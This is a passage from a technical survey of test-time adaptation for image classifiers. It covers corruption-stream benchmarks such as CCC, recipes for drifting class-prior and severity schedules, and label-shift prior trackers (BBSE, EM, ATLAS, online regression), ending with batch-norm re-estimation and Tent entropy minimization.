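Severity schedules keep the type of corruption fixed, but many researchers do the reverse, running through the 15 types of ImageNet-C in the usual abrupt sequence with every one at severity 5. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) identifies three weaknesses in this sequence. It is too short to show whether a slowly deteriorating model will eventually fail, even with all 50,000 images for each type, or 750,000 in total. It contains no smooth changes, such as dust gathering on a camera. Its difficulty also jumps from one type to the next. In *Not Every Correction Helps* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues,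 2026), for example, an unadapted vision transformer classified 63.8 percent of images correctly under JPEG compression but only 8.6 percent under reduced contrast, both at severity 5. If a method's accuracy falls during such a sequence, the cause may be the method or a harder corruption.

Press and colleagues designed Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) to remove these weaknesses. They construct it as follows:

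1. They divide the severity scale more finely, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, by interpolating the settings of the original corruptions. This gives 21 levels.
2. They apply two corruptions to each image, one after the other. Fifteen types form 210 ordered pairs, and each pair has 21 × 21 combinations of severity, or 92,610 combinations in all.
3. They measure the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every combination, which takes more than 463 million corrupted images.
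4. They choose a target accuracy of 34, 17 or 2 percent, and start with a single corruption at the severity that comes closest to it.
5. They move to the next corruption in small steps. Each step either lowers the severity of the old corruption by 0.25 or raises that of the new one by 0.25, whichever keeps the accuracy closer to the target.
6. At each step they draw 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, crop and flip them at random, and apply the two corruptions.
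7. When the old corruption has faded out completely, they repeat the process with the next type.

For example, a transition that starts and ends at severity 3 takes 12 steps down and 12 steps up, or 24,000 images at the fastest speed and 120,000 at the slowest. CCC has 27 runs of 7.5 million images each, one for each combination of three target accuracies, three speeds and three random orders of the corruptions. On these runs, some adapting models that seemed stable on the shorter sequence became less accurate than the unadapted model.

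The difficulty is constant for a ResNet-50. Some combinations may be easier than others for another network, though Press and colleagues report that unadapted vision transformers also have stable accuracy on CCC. When the difficulty is constant, a fall in an adapting model's accuracy is probably due to the adaptation. But constant difficulty excludes the most ordinary kind of corruption drift, in which a lens gets steadily dirtier and every picture becomes harder to classify. Park and colleagues' streams can represent this drift because they vary the severity of a fixed corruption type, but a fall in accuracy on them is harder to attribute to the adaptation.

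Corruptions in CCC and in the severity-5 sequence follow a simple order, but weather comes and goes irregularly. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested their method on four arrangements of ImageNet-C:

- The usual sequence of types at severity 5, with abrupt changes.
- A stream in which corruptions recur for uneven durations and with uneven frequency.
- A mixture in which images with different corruptions arrive interleaved.
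- Ten repetitions of the full cycle of corruptions.

The uneven stream is the hardest for methods that store statistics of past inputs, because those statistics may describe a corruption that ended long ago or one that is about to return. An experimenter can generate such a stream by randomly drawing the next corruption type and its duration at each change. A skewed distribution of durations produces many short episodes and a few very long ones.

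The interleaved mixture includes varied corruptions but no drift, because their proportions stay the same over time. It is a useful control because a method that fails on it has trouble with mixed inputs, not only with change. In the repeated cycle, an unadapted model scores the same in every repetition, so any difference between the first and the tenth must come from the adaptation.

### Runs of the same class

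All the schedules for class priors draw labels independently within each step, so they do not reproduce long runs of the same label, such as when a herd of deer stays in front of the camera. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction*, tested image-text models under two conditions where labels are not independent. In one, each batch contains only a few of the possible classes. In the other, images arrive in a stream whose temporal label correlation depends on a Dirichlet parameter, ξ.

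One of two simple ways to use a Dirichlet distribution for this purpose is to divide the stream into slots and draw new class shares for each slot. With K classes, the chance that two images from the same slot belong to the same class is then (ξ + 1)/(Kξ + 1). For ten classes, this is 55 percent at ξ = 0.1, 18 percent at ξ = 1 and 11 percent at ξ = 10, close to the 10 percent of a balanced, uncorrelated stream. At ξ = 0.1, the class shares move by about 1.65 on average from one slot to the next, nearly as far as a full switch under the square schedule. V_T is therefore very large if the slots are short.

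The other way starts from a fixed stock of images in each class and draws the share that goes into each slot from a Dirichlet distribution. A small ξ puts most of a class into a few slots. Because the class totals are fixed, this is closer to pure temporal correlation, with no lasting change in the priors. A value of ξ alone does not describe a stream, because the same ξ produces different degrees of clustering in the two constructions, and in the second the clustering also depends on the number of slots.

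### Crossing prior schedules with severity schedules

In a deployment, the two kinds of drift can coincide, follow each other or be unrelated. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* that class priors often change faster than image appearance. For example, a car that stops at a traffic light meets a different mix of objects in the same weather. They object to an earlier experimental design in which priors and appearance could change only at the same time. In their own streams, the priors also change while the corruption stays the same, and class imbalance ranges from mild to so severe that only one class appears at a time.

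The relative timing affects even an unadapted model. In the two-class example from the previous section, the model has recalls of 0.90 and 0.80 on clean inputs and 0.50 and 0.75 on corrupted ones. Suppose the share of class A switches between 80 and 20 percent and the inputs switch between clean and corrupted, both on square schedules with the same period.

| Timing | Conditions in the stream | Average accuracy (%) |
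|---|---|---|
| In step | clean with 80% A; corrupted with 20% A | 79.0 |
| Opposite | clean with 20% A; corrupted with 80% A | 68.5 |
| A quarter period apart | all four combinations, for equal times | 73.8 |

The three streams have the same average class mix, prior variation and number of corrupted inputs, but accuracy differs between them by up to 10.5 points. A study that uses only one timing could therefore make the same drift look mild or severe. If the priors and the corruption change together, it is also impossible to tell which change caused a method to fail. Delaying one by a quarter period separates them, because only one then changes at a time.

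The following recipe covers these cases:

1. Start from the held-out images and corrupted copies that served for the accuracy map, and reserve the four extra corruption types for tuning.
2. Choose two sets of class shares as endpoints, preferably from records of the deployment. Extreme endpoints use up images quickly. With ten images per step, 10,000 steps of the square schedule in the table need about 55,000 images of one class, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 1,000, so each would appear about 55 times.
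3. Define one weight for the priors, α_t, and a separate one for severity, β_t. Let each be constant, linear, square or Bernoulli, which gives 16 combinations. The constant schedules show what each kind of drift does alone.
4. For the periodic combinations, run the stream in step (β_t = α_t), opposite (β_t = 1 − α_t) and a quarter period apart. For the Bernoulli schedules, add a version with independent switches.
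5. At each step, draw the labels from π_t, choose an image for each label, and apply the corruption at the severity given by β_t. For smooth changes, interpolate the corruption's settings as in CCC.
6. To add runs of one class, repeat the previous label with a fixed probability and otherwise draw a new one from π_t. A probability of 0.9 gives runs of at least ten images on average. If the priors are constant, this leaves each class's long-run share unchanged.
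7. Save the finished stream, so that every method receives the same images in the same order, and run the unadapted model on it first. Repeat the random schedules with several seeds.
8. Report V_T, the average class shares, the number of images per step, and the total change in severity, Σ|s_t − s_(t−1)|.

Published streams cover only part of this range. Bai and colleagues vary the priors but not the corruption. CCC draws its images at random from a balanced set, so its priors are constant. Park and colleagues vary priors and severity, but in separate experiments. Li and colleagues vary both priors and corruption, but each corruption stays fixed for a period before another replaces it. Their streams therefore do not test a method on gradual changes in both, such as a lens slowly getting dirtier while the seasons change the species mix.

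In all of these streams, the corruption is also independent of the class. At a real site it may not be, since a nocturnal species appears mostly in dark, noisy pictures, and fog may be most common in the season when one species migrates. An experimenter with even a few hundred labeled pictures from the site can measure how often each class appears under each condition and draw each image's corruption according to its label.

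## Tracking class priors without labels

When only the class priors drift, a system can correct its network's output probabilities without changing the network. The correction depends on the current priors, which the system has to estimate from the network's predictions when it has no labels. Every method in this section assumes that the inputs within each class keep the distribution they had in training.

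### Correcting the source model's probabilities

Let the subscript 0 mark the source distribution, as step zero of the stream. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class in training and at time t:

p_0(y|x) = p(x|y) π_0(y) / p_0(x)

p_t(y|x) = p(x|y) π_t(y) / p_t(x)

Under label shift, p(x|y) is the same in both equations. Solving the source equation for p(x|y) and substituting the result into the current one gives

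p_t(y|x) = p_0(y|x) · [π_t(y) / π_0(y)] · [p_0(x) / p_t(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

p_t(y|x) ∝ p_0(y|x) · π_t(y) / π_0(y)

For the dusk picture, the formula gives the same result as the earlier calculation. The probability of a deer drops from two thirds to 18 percent when deer fall to 10 percent of the animals.

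With two classes that were equally common in training, the correction only moves the decision threshold. The system should answer A when the source model's probability of A exceeds 1 − π_t(A). If A falls to 20 percent of the data, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

The formula divides by π_0(y), so every class must have appeared in training. It also multiplies the predicted probabilities as if they were exact, so they must be calibrated. In *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) therefore apply temperature scaling first. This divides the network's raw scores by a single constant, fitted on held-out labeled data, so that the predicted probabilities better match actual frequencies.

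### Estimating priors from predicted labels

The share of inputs that a model labels A is a biased estimate of the share that are A, because the model makes mistakes. Black-box shift estimation (BBSE), which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018, removes this bias using the error rates on source data. Bai and colleagues apply it to each batch in a stream:

1. On held-out labeled source data, measure the confusion matrix C. Its entry C_ij is the fraction of inputs of true class j that the model labels i.
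2. In the current batch, compute the share of inputs that receive each label, ρ_t.
3. Solve ρ_t = C π_t for the priors, which gives π_t = C⁻¹ ρ_t.

The equation in step 3 follows from the law of total probability. The share of inputs the model labels A is the share of true As times the rate at which it labels them A, plus the corresponding product for every other class. BBSE uses only the predicted labels, so it works with any classifier whose confusion matrix has an inverse.

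In the two-class example from earlier, the model labels 90 percent of clean As and 20 percent of clean Bs as A. The share labeled A is therefore 0.90π + 0.20(1 − π) = 0.20 + 0.70π, where π is the true share of A. If the model labels 34 percent of the inputs A, the estimate of π is (0.34 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.20.

This estimate is very noisy for small batches. For n independent inputs, the standard error of the labeled share is √(0.34 × 0.66 / n), and dividing it by 0.70 gives the standard error of the estimated prior. That is about 0.07 with 100 inputs. With 10 inputs it is about 0.21, as large as the prior, and about one batch in ten gives a negative estimate. A negative estimate would raise the decision threshold above 1, so the system would never answer A.

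Estimates below 0 or above 1 are still useful if the system averages them before using them. A single input gives an estimate of 1.14 for class A's share if the model labels it A, and −0.29 if the model labels it B. With 34% of inputs labeled A, these estimates average to 0.34 × 1.14 − 0.66 × 0.29 = 0.20, the true share. If the system first clipped each estimate to the range from 0 to 1, the average would be 0.34, the uncorrected share of inputs labeled A.

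The noise also depends on how well the model separates the classes. On the corrupted inputs in the same example, the model labels 50 percent of As and 25 percent of Bs as A, so the divisor is 0.25 instead of 0.70. Even with the correct matrix for those inputs, the standard error with 100 inputs would be about 0.18. With the clean matrix, the estimate would also be biased. For more than two classes, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, σ, replaces the divisor, and the inversion amplifies noise more as σ approaches zero.

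Errors in the confusion matrix do not average out over time. Suppose the model labels 22 percent of Bs as A, but the held-out data gave a rate of 20 percent. When A makes up 20 percent of the stream, the model labels 35.6 percent of inputs A, and BBSE's estimate of A's share settles at about 22 percent however long the stream runs. Only more held-out data would reduce this error.

### Estimating priors from predicted probabilities

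BBSE treats an input that the model labels A with 51 percent confidence the same as one that it labels A with 99 percent confidence. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker described an alternative in 2002 that uses the probabilities. It is an expectation-maximization procedure, which alternates between guessing the unknown labels and updating the priors to fit the guesses:

1. Start with a guess for the current priors, such as equal shares.
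2. Correct the probabilities of every input in the batch for those priors, using the formula above.
3. Average the corrected probabilities of each class over the batch. The averages are the new priors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the priors stop changing.

In the two-class example, suppose that A and B were equally common in training, and that the model's probability of A is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) = 0.82 for every input it labels A and 0.11 for every input it labels B. If it labels 34 percent of the inputs A, the expectation-maximization estimate of A's share starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.35, 0.28 and 0.25 in the first three rounds. It then approaches 0.20, the same answer as BBSE. The two methods can differ when the model's probabilities carry more information than its labels, or when the probabilities are wrong. Expectation-maximization estimates always lie between 0 and 1.

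Expectation-maximization and BBSE can each fail badly where the other works. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, compared them on classifiers trained with very unequal class shares. On CIFAR-100, with 50 times as many training images in the most common class as in the rarest, accuracy after correction was 52.9 percent with expectation-maximization and 45.1 percent with BBSE. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet, it was 46.0 percent with expectation-maximization and 50.9 percent with BBSE. Rare classes may explain both failures. A model that seldom recognizes them has a nearly singular confusion matrix, and its probabilities for them may be badly calibrated.

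### Pooling estimates over time

A tracker can reduce the noise by averaging the estimates from many steps, but an average over past steps lags behind a changing prior. Suppose that each step's estimate has a standard error s and that the true share of a class changes steadily by r per step. An average over the last w steps has a standard error of s/√w, and it lags by about rw/2 because its estimates are w/2 steps old on average. The expected squared error is

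s²/w + (rw/2)²

which is smallest when w = (2s²/r²)^(1/3). If a camera took ten pictures an hour, s would be about 0.21 in the two-class example. At the rate of change of the more changeable camera in the study by Jeon and colleagues, the best window would be about 70 hours, with a typical error of 0.03. At the steadier camera's rate, it would be about ten days, with an error just under 0.02.

Nobody knows r in advance, so early work compared fixed choices. Wu and colleagues average the BBSE estimates from all past steps, which they call Follow the History (FTH). A variant, Follow the Fixed Window History (FTFWH), averages only the last w steps. They tested both on the CIFAR-10 streams described earlier, in which the class mix alternates between mostly dogs and mostly cats and one image arrives per step. The table gives the error rates they reported in 2021, in percent. ROGD is a gradient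 method, explained below.

| Method | Period 100 | Period 1,000 | Period 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 |
| FTH | 10.27 | 10.25 | 10.33 |
| FTFWH, window 100 | 12.15 | 8.85 | 8.46 |
| FTFWH, window 1,000 | 10.25 | 11.16 | 7.84 |
| FTFWH, window 10,000 | 10.26 | 10.26 | 10.83 |
| ROGD | 10.24 | 10.21 | 10.05 |

Windows much shorter than the period gave the lowest errors, but each window did worst when its length equaled the period. If each mix lasted one period, a window of that length held only the old mix just after a switch and didn't fill with the new one until just before the next switch, so the correction favored the wrong animal about half the time. Windows much longer than the period returned the long-run average, as FTH does.

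FTH never beat the best fixed correction by more than a small margin. That correction, which requires the true priors in hindsight, had an error of about 10.2 percent on all three streams. FTH is a safe choice when the priors differ from those in training but hardly drift. On a stream with a constant class mix, it cut the error from 12.4 to 7.7 percent.

Wu and colleagues also tested the methods on real drift, using abstracts of computer-science papers in order of submission. The task was to assign each paper to one of 23 subject categories, whose popularity changes over the years. On a test stream of 58,437 papers, the unadapted model had an error of 27.2 percent, while FTH and the best fixed correction both had 25.6 percent. FTFWH did worse than FTH with every window size. With a window of 100 papers, its error was 30.1 percent, worse than with no correction, probably because 100 papers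 provide only about four per category. Either the category proportions changed little during the test period or none of the methods could track the changes.

### Learning the correction by gradient descent

A system can also search for the class weights that minimize the estimated error, instead of inserting an estimated prior into the formula. Wu and colleagues replace π_t in the correction with an adjustable vector of class weights, q. For any q, they can use held-out source data to estimate how often the corrected model misclassifies each class. Multiplying these per-class error rates by the estimated current priors and adding them up gives an estimate of the current error without current labels. At each step, the method, which Bai and colleagues call ROGD, moves q slightly in the direction that reduces this estimate, then projects it back onto the set of valid class shares.

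The gradient of the measured error is zero almost everywhere, because on finite data a tiny change in q usually alters no prediction. Wu and colleagues therefore either estimate the gradient by comparing the error at values of q that are farther apart, or replace the error with a smooth substitute, one minus the probability given to the true class. The substitute gave slightly lower errors on CIFAR-10, and the table above uses it. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the error is a convex function of q, which rules out local minima where the search could get stuck. Wu and colleagues found this approximately true in their experiments but did not prove it.

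UOGD, from Bai and colleagues, adjusts the classifier's parameters θ instead. Let R_0,k(θ) be the average loss on stored source examples of class k. The estimated current loss is

R̂_t(θ) = Σ_k π̂_t(k) · R_0,k(θ)

where π̂_t is the BBSE estimate from the current batch. UOGD takes one gradient step on this loss per batch, with a fixed step size η. In effect, it keeps training the classifier on the old labeled data, reweighted to match the current class mix. The estimate is correct on average, although the BBSE estimates for individual batches can be negative. In their experiments, θ covers only a logistic regression that maps fixed image features to classes, and the network that produces the features does not change.

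Once deployment begins, FTH and FTFWH need to store only the confusion matrix and the training priors, while UOGD needs a set of labeled examples throughout. The strict online setting does not allow storing such a set.

### ATLAS and its regret bound

The step size in UOGD has the same trade-off as the length of a window. Small steps average over many batches and react slowly, whereas large steps react quickly and follow the noise. Bai and colleagues avoid choosing one by running many copies of UOGD in parallel, a method they call ATLAS:

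1. Choose a set of step sizes, each twice as large as the one before. For a stream of 10,000 steps, their formula gives nine, and the largest is 256 times the smallest.
2. After each batch, update every copy with its own step size.
3. Add up each copy's estimated losses so far, and give it a weight proportional to exp(−ε × total estimated loss), where ε is a constant.
4. Average the parameters of all copies with these weights, and classify the next batch with the result.

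A copy whose step size suits the drift accumulates less estimated loss and soon dominates the average.

Bai and colleagues measure success by dynamic regret, the total extra loss compared with the best model for each separate time step:

Regret_T = Σ_(t=1..T) [R_t(θ_t) − min_θ R_t(θ)]

Wu and colleagues' guarantees compare their methods only with the best single correction for the whole stream, which may be poor if the priors vary widely. For ATLAS, Bai and colleagues prove that the expected dynamic regret is at most of order V_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3), or √T if the prior variation V_T is close to zero. UOGD has the same guarantee only if an engineer sets its step size in proportion to (V_T/T)^(1/3), which requires knowing V_T. No method can achieve a better order in the worst case.

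The exponents follow from the sliding-window calculation. With the best window, the error in the estimated prior is proportional to r^(1/3), where r is the drift per step. If the extra loss is proportional to that error and r = V_T/T, the total extra loss over T steps is proportional to T × (V_T/T)^(1/3) = V_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

The bound on average regret per step grows slowly with the amount of drift. The square schedule has 200 times the prior variation, V_T, of the linear one, but its bound is only about six times as large. The bound also falls slowly as the stream gets longer. If V_T grows in proportion to √T, as it does under the square, sine and Bernoulli schedules, the bound is of order T^(−1/6), so halving it takes a stream 64 times as long.

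The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Only the class priors change, and every class appears in the training data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, and there are enough source data to treat it and the per-class losses as exact.
- The loss is a convex function of the parameters, which stay within a bounded region where the loss and its gradients are also bounded.

Convexity holds for logistic regression on fixed features but not for a whole deep network. The bound also applies to the average over possible streams, so a single run can do worse.

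ATLAS-ADA, an extension from the same paper, adds a guess about the next step's priors. Before each prediction, every copy takes an extra step toward the parameters that suit the guess. The guess can come from a window average, a buffer of past estimates checked for periodic patterns, a clustering of past priors, or an estimate from the current batch. The bound becomes V_T^(1/3) · G_T^(1/3) · T^(1/3), where G_T measures how far off the guesses are. If the guesses are bad, G_T is proportional to T and the bound has the same order as the one for ATLAS, so a poor guess worsens the bound by at most a constant factor.

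### How ATLAS performed in 2022

Bai and colleagues first compared the methods on synthetic data with three classes, 100 inputs per step and 10,000 steps. The table gives the average error in percent. FTFWH used a window of 100 steps, and the version of ATLAS-ADA shown based its guess on the current batch.

| Method | Linear | Square | Sine | Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 7.87 | 7.87 | 7.34 | 7.79 |
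| FTH | 4.70 | 6.50 | 6.36 | 6.60 |
| FTFWH | 5.27 | 6.52 | 6.36 | 6.60 |
| ROGD | 6.08 | 7.11 | 6.87 | 6.40 |
| UOGD | 5.35 | 6.17 | 6.37 | 5.46 |
| ATLAS | 5.44 | 4.27 | 5.75 | 4.04 |
| ATLAS-ADA | 5.40 | 3.33 | 5.48 | 3.19 |

ATLAS was far better than the averaging methods under abrupt switches, but its advantage was smaller under the sine schedule. The guess from the current batch helped most after a switch, because it let the system react before classifying the first batch with the new mix. With only one input per step, that guess is too noisy, and clustering past priors worked best, cutting ATLAS's error under the sine schedule from 6.90 to 5.25 percent.

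FTH had the lowest error under linear drift, 4.70 percent against 5.44 for ATLAS, even though halfway through the stream its average reflects only half of the shift that has occurred. The 100-step window contained 10,000 inputs and lagged by only about 50 steps, so its estimate was nearly exact, but its error was higher than FTH's. If the source model's probabilities were exact, a nearly exact prior should not give a higher error than one so far out of date. The probabilities were probably miscalibrated, so that a weaker correction happened to work better.

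That result did not hold on CIFAR-10, where ten images arrived per step. Under linear drift, UOGD had the lowest error of these methods at 15.5 percent, compared with 15.8 for ATLAS and 17.4 for FTH. Under Bernoulli drift, the unadapted model had an error of 20.8 percent. UOGD, which uses a single fixed step size, reduced it to 15.9, ATLAS to 15.0, and ATLAS-ADA to 14.8. Most of ATLAS's gain therefore came from retraining the final classifier on reweighted data, and less than one point came from combining step sizes.

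The phone-sensor readings described earlier test the methods on real changes in class mix. Bai and colleagues trained the source model on 30,000 labeled readings, and all the data came from 11 days. ATLAS and ATLAS-ADA had lower average errors over the whole stream than the other methods, although the paper shows this only as curves. When the researchers sampled the readings more sparsely to make the drift faster, ATLAS-ADA shifted its weight to larger step sizes. Its error stayed close to that of the best single step size at every speed, whereas small steps did well under slow drift but failed under fast drift.

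This is better evidence for automatic step sizes than the simulations, because nobody chose the drift to suit a schedule. But it doesn't show that label shift was the only change. A phone may produce different readings in a bag than in a hand, even if its owner is walking in both cases.

### Tracking priors as online regression

Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) separate tracking from training in *Online Label Shift*. They observe that each BBSE estimate equals the true prior plus zero-mean random noise. Tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements is a standard problem called online regression. At each step, an algorithm predicts the current value and then receives a noisy measurement of it. The algorithm is scored by the total squared error of its predictions.

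Their method works as follows:

1. Run the source model on the new input and multiply its vector of probabilities by the inverse of a confusion matrix that records average probabilities instead of label rates. This gives a noisy measurement of the priors.
2. Pass the measurement to a regression algorithm called FLH-FTL. It maintains running averages that started at different times and gives more weight to those that have predicted recent measurements well.
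3. Use the weighted average as π_t in the correction formula for the next input.

After a long quiet period, the averages with long histories have the least noise and dominate. After an abrupt change, those long averages include many outdated measurements, so averages that started recently dominate instead. The method thus adjusts its window without knowing V_T.

If the loss changes at most in proportion to the error in the prior, the regret is at most proportional to the sum of those errors. The regression algorithm keeps the sum of squared errors to order T^(1/3) · V_T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the errors is then at most of order √(T × T^(1/3) · V_T^(2/3)) = V_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3), the same order as for ATLAS. This argument doesn't require the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, so the source model can be a deep network or a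 random forest. The bound still depends on the confusion matrix and grows as the matrix's smallest singular value approaches zero.

Baby and colleagues ran the comparison again with less held-out labeled data and streams of 1,000 steps, with ten inputs per step. The table shows the average errors, in percent, under Bernoulli drift. Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale images of clothing.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | Fashion-MNIST |
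|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| FTH | 11 | 10 | 8.5 |
| FTFWH | 11 | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| ROGD | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| UOGD | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| ATLAS | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| Online regression | 10 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Correction with the true priors | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

ATLAS now tied with FTH or did worse. It retrains the classifier on the held-out data, so it performs poorly when those data are scarce. The shorter streams may also have hurt it, since its copies had less time to learn which step size to use. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, the errors of the competing methods fell as Baby and colleagues enlarged the held-out set, while the error of online regression hardly changed. Online regression therefore leaves more labeled images for the original training set, and adding them there improved its accuracy further.

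Online regression had a clear advantage only under abrupt changes. Under abrupt Bernoulli drift on CIFAR-10, its mean squared error in the priors was 0.17, against 0.27 for FTH. Under the gradual sine schedule, the errors were 0.13 and 0.14, and both methods misclassified 11 percent of the images. Baby and colleagues report that results on the locomotion data were similar to those on the simulated streams.

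The last row of the table shows that a correction with the true priors would have nearly halved the best tracker's error on CIFAR-10. Part of this gap arises because the stream contains only one class about half of the time, and the true priors alone then identify the class. The mix also has a near 3 percent chance of switching at each step, so it changes about every 30 steps, and a tracker loses accuracy each time until it catches up.

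### Bayesian estimators from 2025 and 2026

Averages of noisy estimates are especially unreliable with hundreds of classes, because most classes rarely appear in a batch. Hu and Barria address this with a Dirichlet distribution over the class shares, which acts like a stock of imaginary past inputs, or pseudo-counts, for each class. Their online method, online-FMAPLS, processes one input at a time:

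1. Correct the source model's probabilities for the current estimate of the priors, as in expectation-maximization.
2. Add the corrected probabilities to the pseudo-counts, subtract one from each class, and rescale the result to obtain new priors.
3. Set the new pseudo-counts in proportion to the new priors, with a constant c that controls their total.

A larger c means more pseudo-counts, so each new input changes the estimate less. It makes the estimate more accurate but slower to converge. (The full update also includes a term for the preceding input.)

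On the unbalanced version of ImageNet, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true priors and online-FMAPLS's estimates was 0.22, compared with 0.35 for BBSE and 1.58 for expectation-maximization. After correction, the classifier was 52.2 percent accurate, compared with 50.9 percent with BBSE. A version of FMAPLS that processes the whole test set at once reached 52.8 percent. On CIFAR-100, with a milder training imbalance of 5 to 1, the online method was no more accurate than the others, with 68.1 percent compared with 68.3 for BBSE and 68.5 for expectation-maximization.

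All these tests used priors that differed from those in training but stayed fixed. On CIFAR-100, the estimates took 1,500 to 2,000 inputs to settle, and on ImageNet they took 10,000 to 11,000. At ten inputs per step, even the CIFAR-100 estimates would take at least 150 steps to settle, which is too slow for priors that switch every 50 steps. A smaller c would speed up the method, but Hu and Barria warn that the estimated priors then gradually drift away from the true ones.

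The printed formula seems to cause such drift by itself. Suppose two classes have estimated shares of 0.4 and 0.6, with 100 pseudo-counts in total, and the new input's corrected probabilities are also 0.4 and 0.6. The estimate should not change, but the new values are 40 − 1 + 0.4 = 39.4 and 60 − 1 + 0.6 = 59.6, which rescale to 0.398 and 0.602. Subtracting one from every class takes proportionally more from the rarer ones. The paper's plots show stable estimates, so the code may differ from the formula, and any implementation is worth testing on a stream with known priors. Leaving out the subtraction turns the update into an ordinary exponential average.

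*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) tracks a decision threshold for two-class problems in which one class is rare. Its method, OBIL, trains five networks on versions of the data with different class balances and combines them to estimate the likelihood ratio p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=0), which does not depend on the class priors. The system predicts the rare class when this ratio exceeds the current odds against that class multiplied by a factor for the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error.

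OBIL tracks the priors by combining the corrected probability for the newest input with the share of the last 100 inputs whose likelihood ratio exceeds 1. A smoothing rule and a per-step limit keep the threshold from changing abruptly. The share of recent inputs is uncorrected and has the same bias that BBSE removes. In the two-class example, it would be 0.34 when the true share is 0.20. In the experiments, the uncorrected share received 40 percent of the weight in the combination.

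Alsulaimawi scored the results by F1, which combines the fraction of rare cases found with the fraction of alarms that are correct. In one test on Yeast4, a small biological dataset, the ratio of rare to common cases was a quarter of its value in training. OBIL scored 0.48, BBSE 0.42 and an unadapted network 0.11. When the ratio was four times its training value, OBIL scored 0.63 and BBSE 0.56. With one network instead of five, OBIL scored only 0.57 in that test, so most of its lead over BBSE seems to come from the ensemble rather than from better tracking of the priors.

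In a simulated stream, the share of the rare class jumped from 3 to 12 percent at step 500, and OBIL's estimate lagged by 30 to 50 steps. The paper's regret bound of order √(T log T) applies only when the priors are constant and the estimated likelihood ratios become exact. Under continual drift, the bound gains a term proportional to the drift per step times T, so the average regret may not fall. Neither Alsulaimawi nor Hu and Barria report comparisons with FTH, ATLAS or online regression, so it is unclear whether the newer estimators would follow a drifting prior better.

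## Adapting to corruptions that change over time

Fog on a lens changes how every class looks, and correcting for class priors cannot undo that. The methods in this section adapt the network or its predictions to the new appearance. The classes stay equally common throughout, and only the inputs change.

### Re-estimating normalization statistics

The simplest adaptation, which Schneider and colleagues tested in 2020, replaces the stored statistics of the batch-normalization layers with ones computed from each incoming batch:

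1. Run the batch through the network up to the first normalization layer.
2. For each feature, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the batch.
3. Replace every value x with γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where γ and β are the scale and shift that the layer learned in training.
4. Pass the results on and repeat at the next normalization layer, which now receives corrected values.
5. Record the predictions and discard μ and σ. No weight in the network changes.

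A single feature is enough to show the effect. Suppose that the feature has a variance of 1 within each of two classes, whose means are 0 and 2. The best boundary is at 1, and the model is right 84 percent of the time. A corruption then adds 1 to every input, so the class means move to 1 and 3. At the old boundary, the model recognizes only 50 percent of the first class and 98 percent of the second, for an accuracy of 74 percent. But the mean of the whole batch has also risen by 1. Subtracting the new mean puts the boundary halfway between the classes again and restores 84 percent. (With unequal classes, the batch mean would depend on the class mix as well as the corruption.)

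Dividing by the new standard deviation also undoes a change of scale, such as a loss of contrast. Neither operation recovers lost information. If noise raises the variance within each class from 1 to 4, accuracy falls to 69 percent, and re-estimation doesn't improve it because the boundary is already optimal.

Results for individual corruptions partly fit this account. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. Re-estimation cut the error from 46.7 to 12.6 percent under reduced contrast, but only from 30.3 to 27.3 percent under JPEG compression. Under Gaussian noise, the error fell from 72.3 to 28.1 percent, probably because noise in the image also shifts the averages of features deeper in the network.

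Batch statistics are computed from the current batch alone, so it makes no difference whether a corruption arrived suddenly, built up slowly or has occurred before. A batch that mixes corruptions is harder to adapt to, because the same mean is used for all of them. If half the inputs in the example are clean and half have 1 added, the boundary ends up at 1.5, and accuracy is 81 percent. That is better than the unadapted model's 79 percent but below the 84 percent possible if each half had its own mean.

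Small batches make the statistics noisy. With 64 inputs, the batch mean in the example has a standard error of about 0.18, and an error of that size lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points. With one input, the batch mean equals the input, so subtracting it leaves zero for every class.

Many newer networks have few batch-normalization statistics to re-estimate. Vision transformers mostly use layer normalization, which computes its statistics from each input separately. A transformer that Wang and colleagues tested on street scenes had only one batch-normalization layer, and re-estimating that layer's statistics lowered the score from 56.7 to 52.0 percent.

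### Entropy minimization

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a training step to normalization. Their loss is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities,

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

which is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally probable. After predicting each batch, Tent takes one gradient step that lowers the average entropy, and the change takes effect from the next batch. It adjusts only γ and β in the normalization layers, which make up less than 1 percent of the model's parameters. The rationale is that confident predictions are more often right, which the paper confirmed on CIFAR-100-C.

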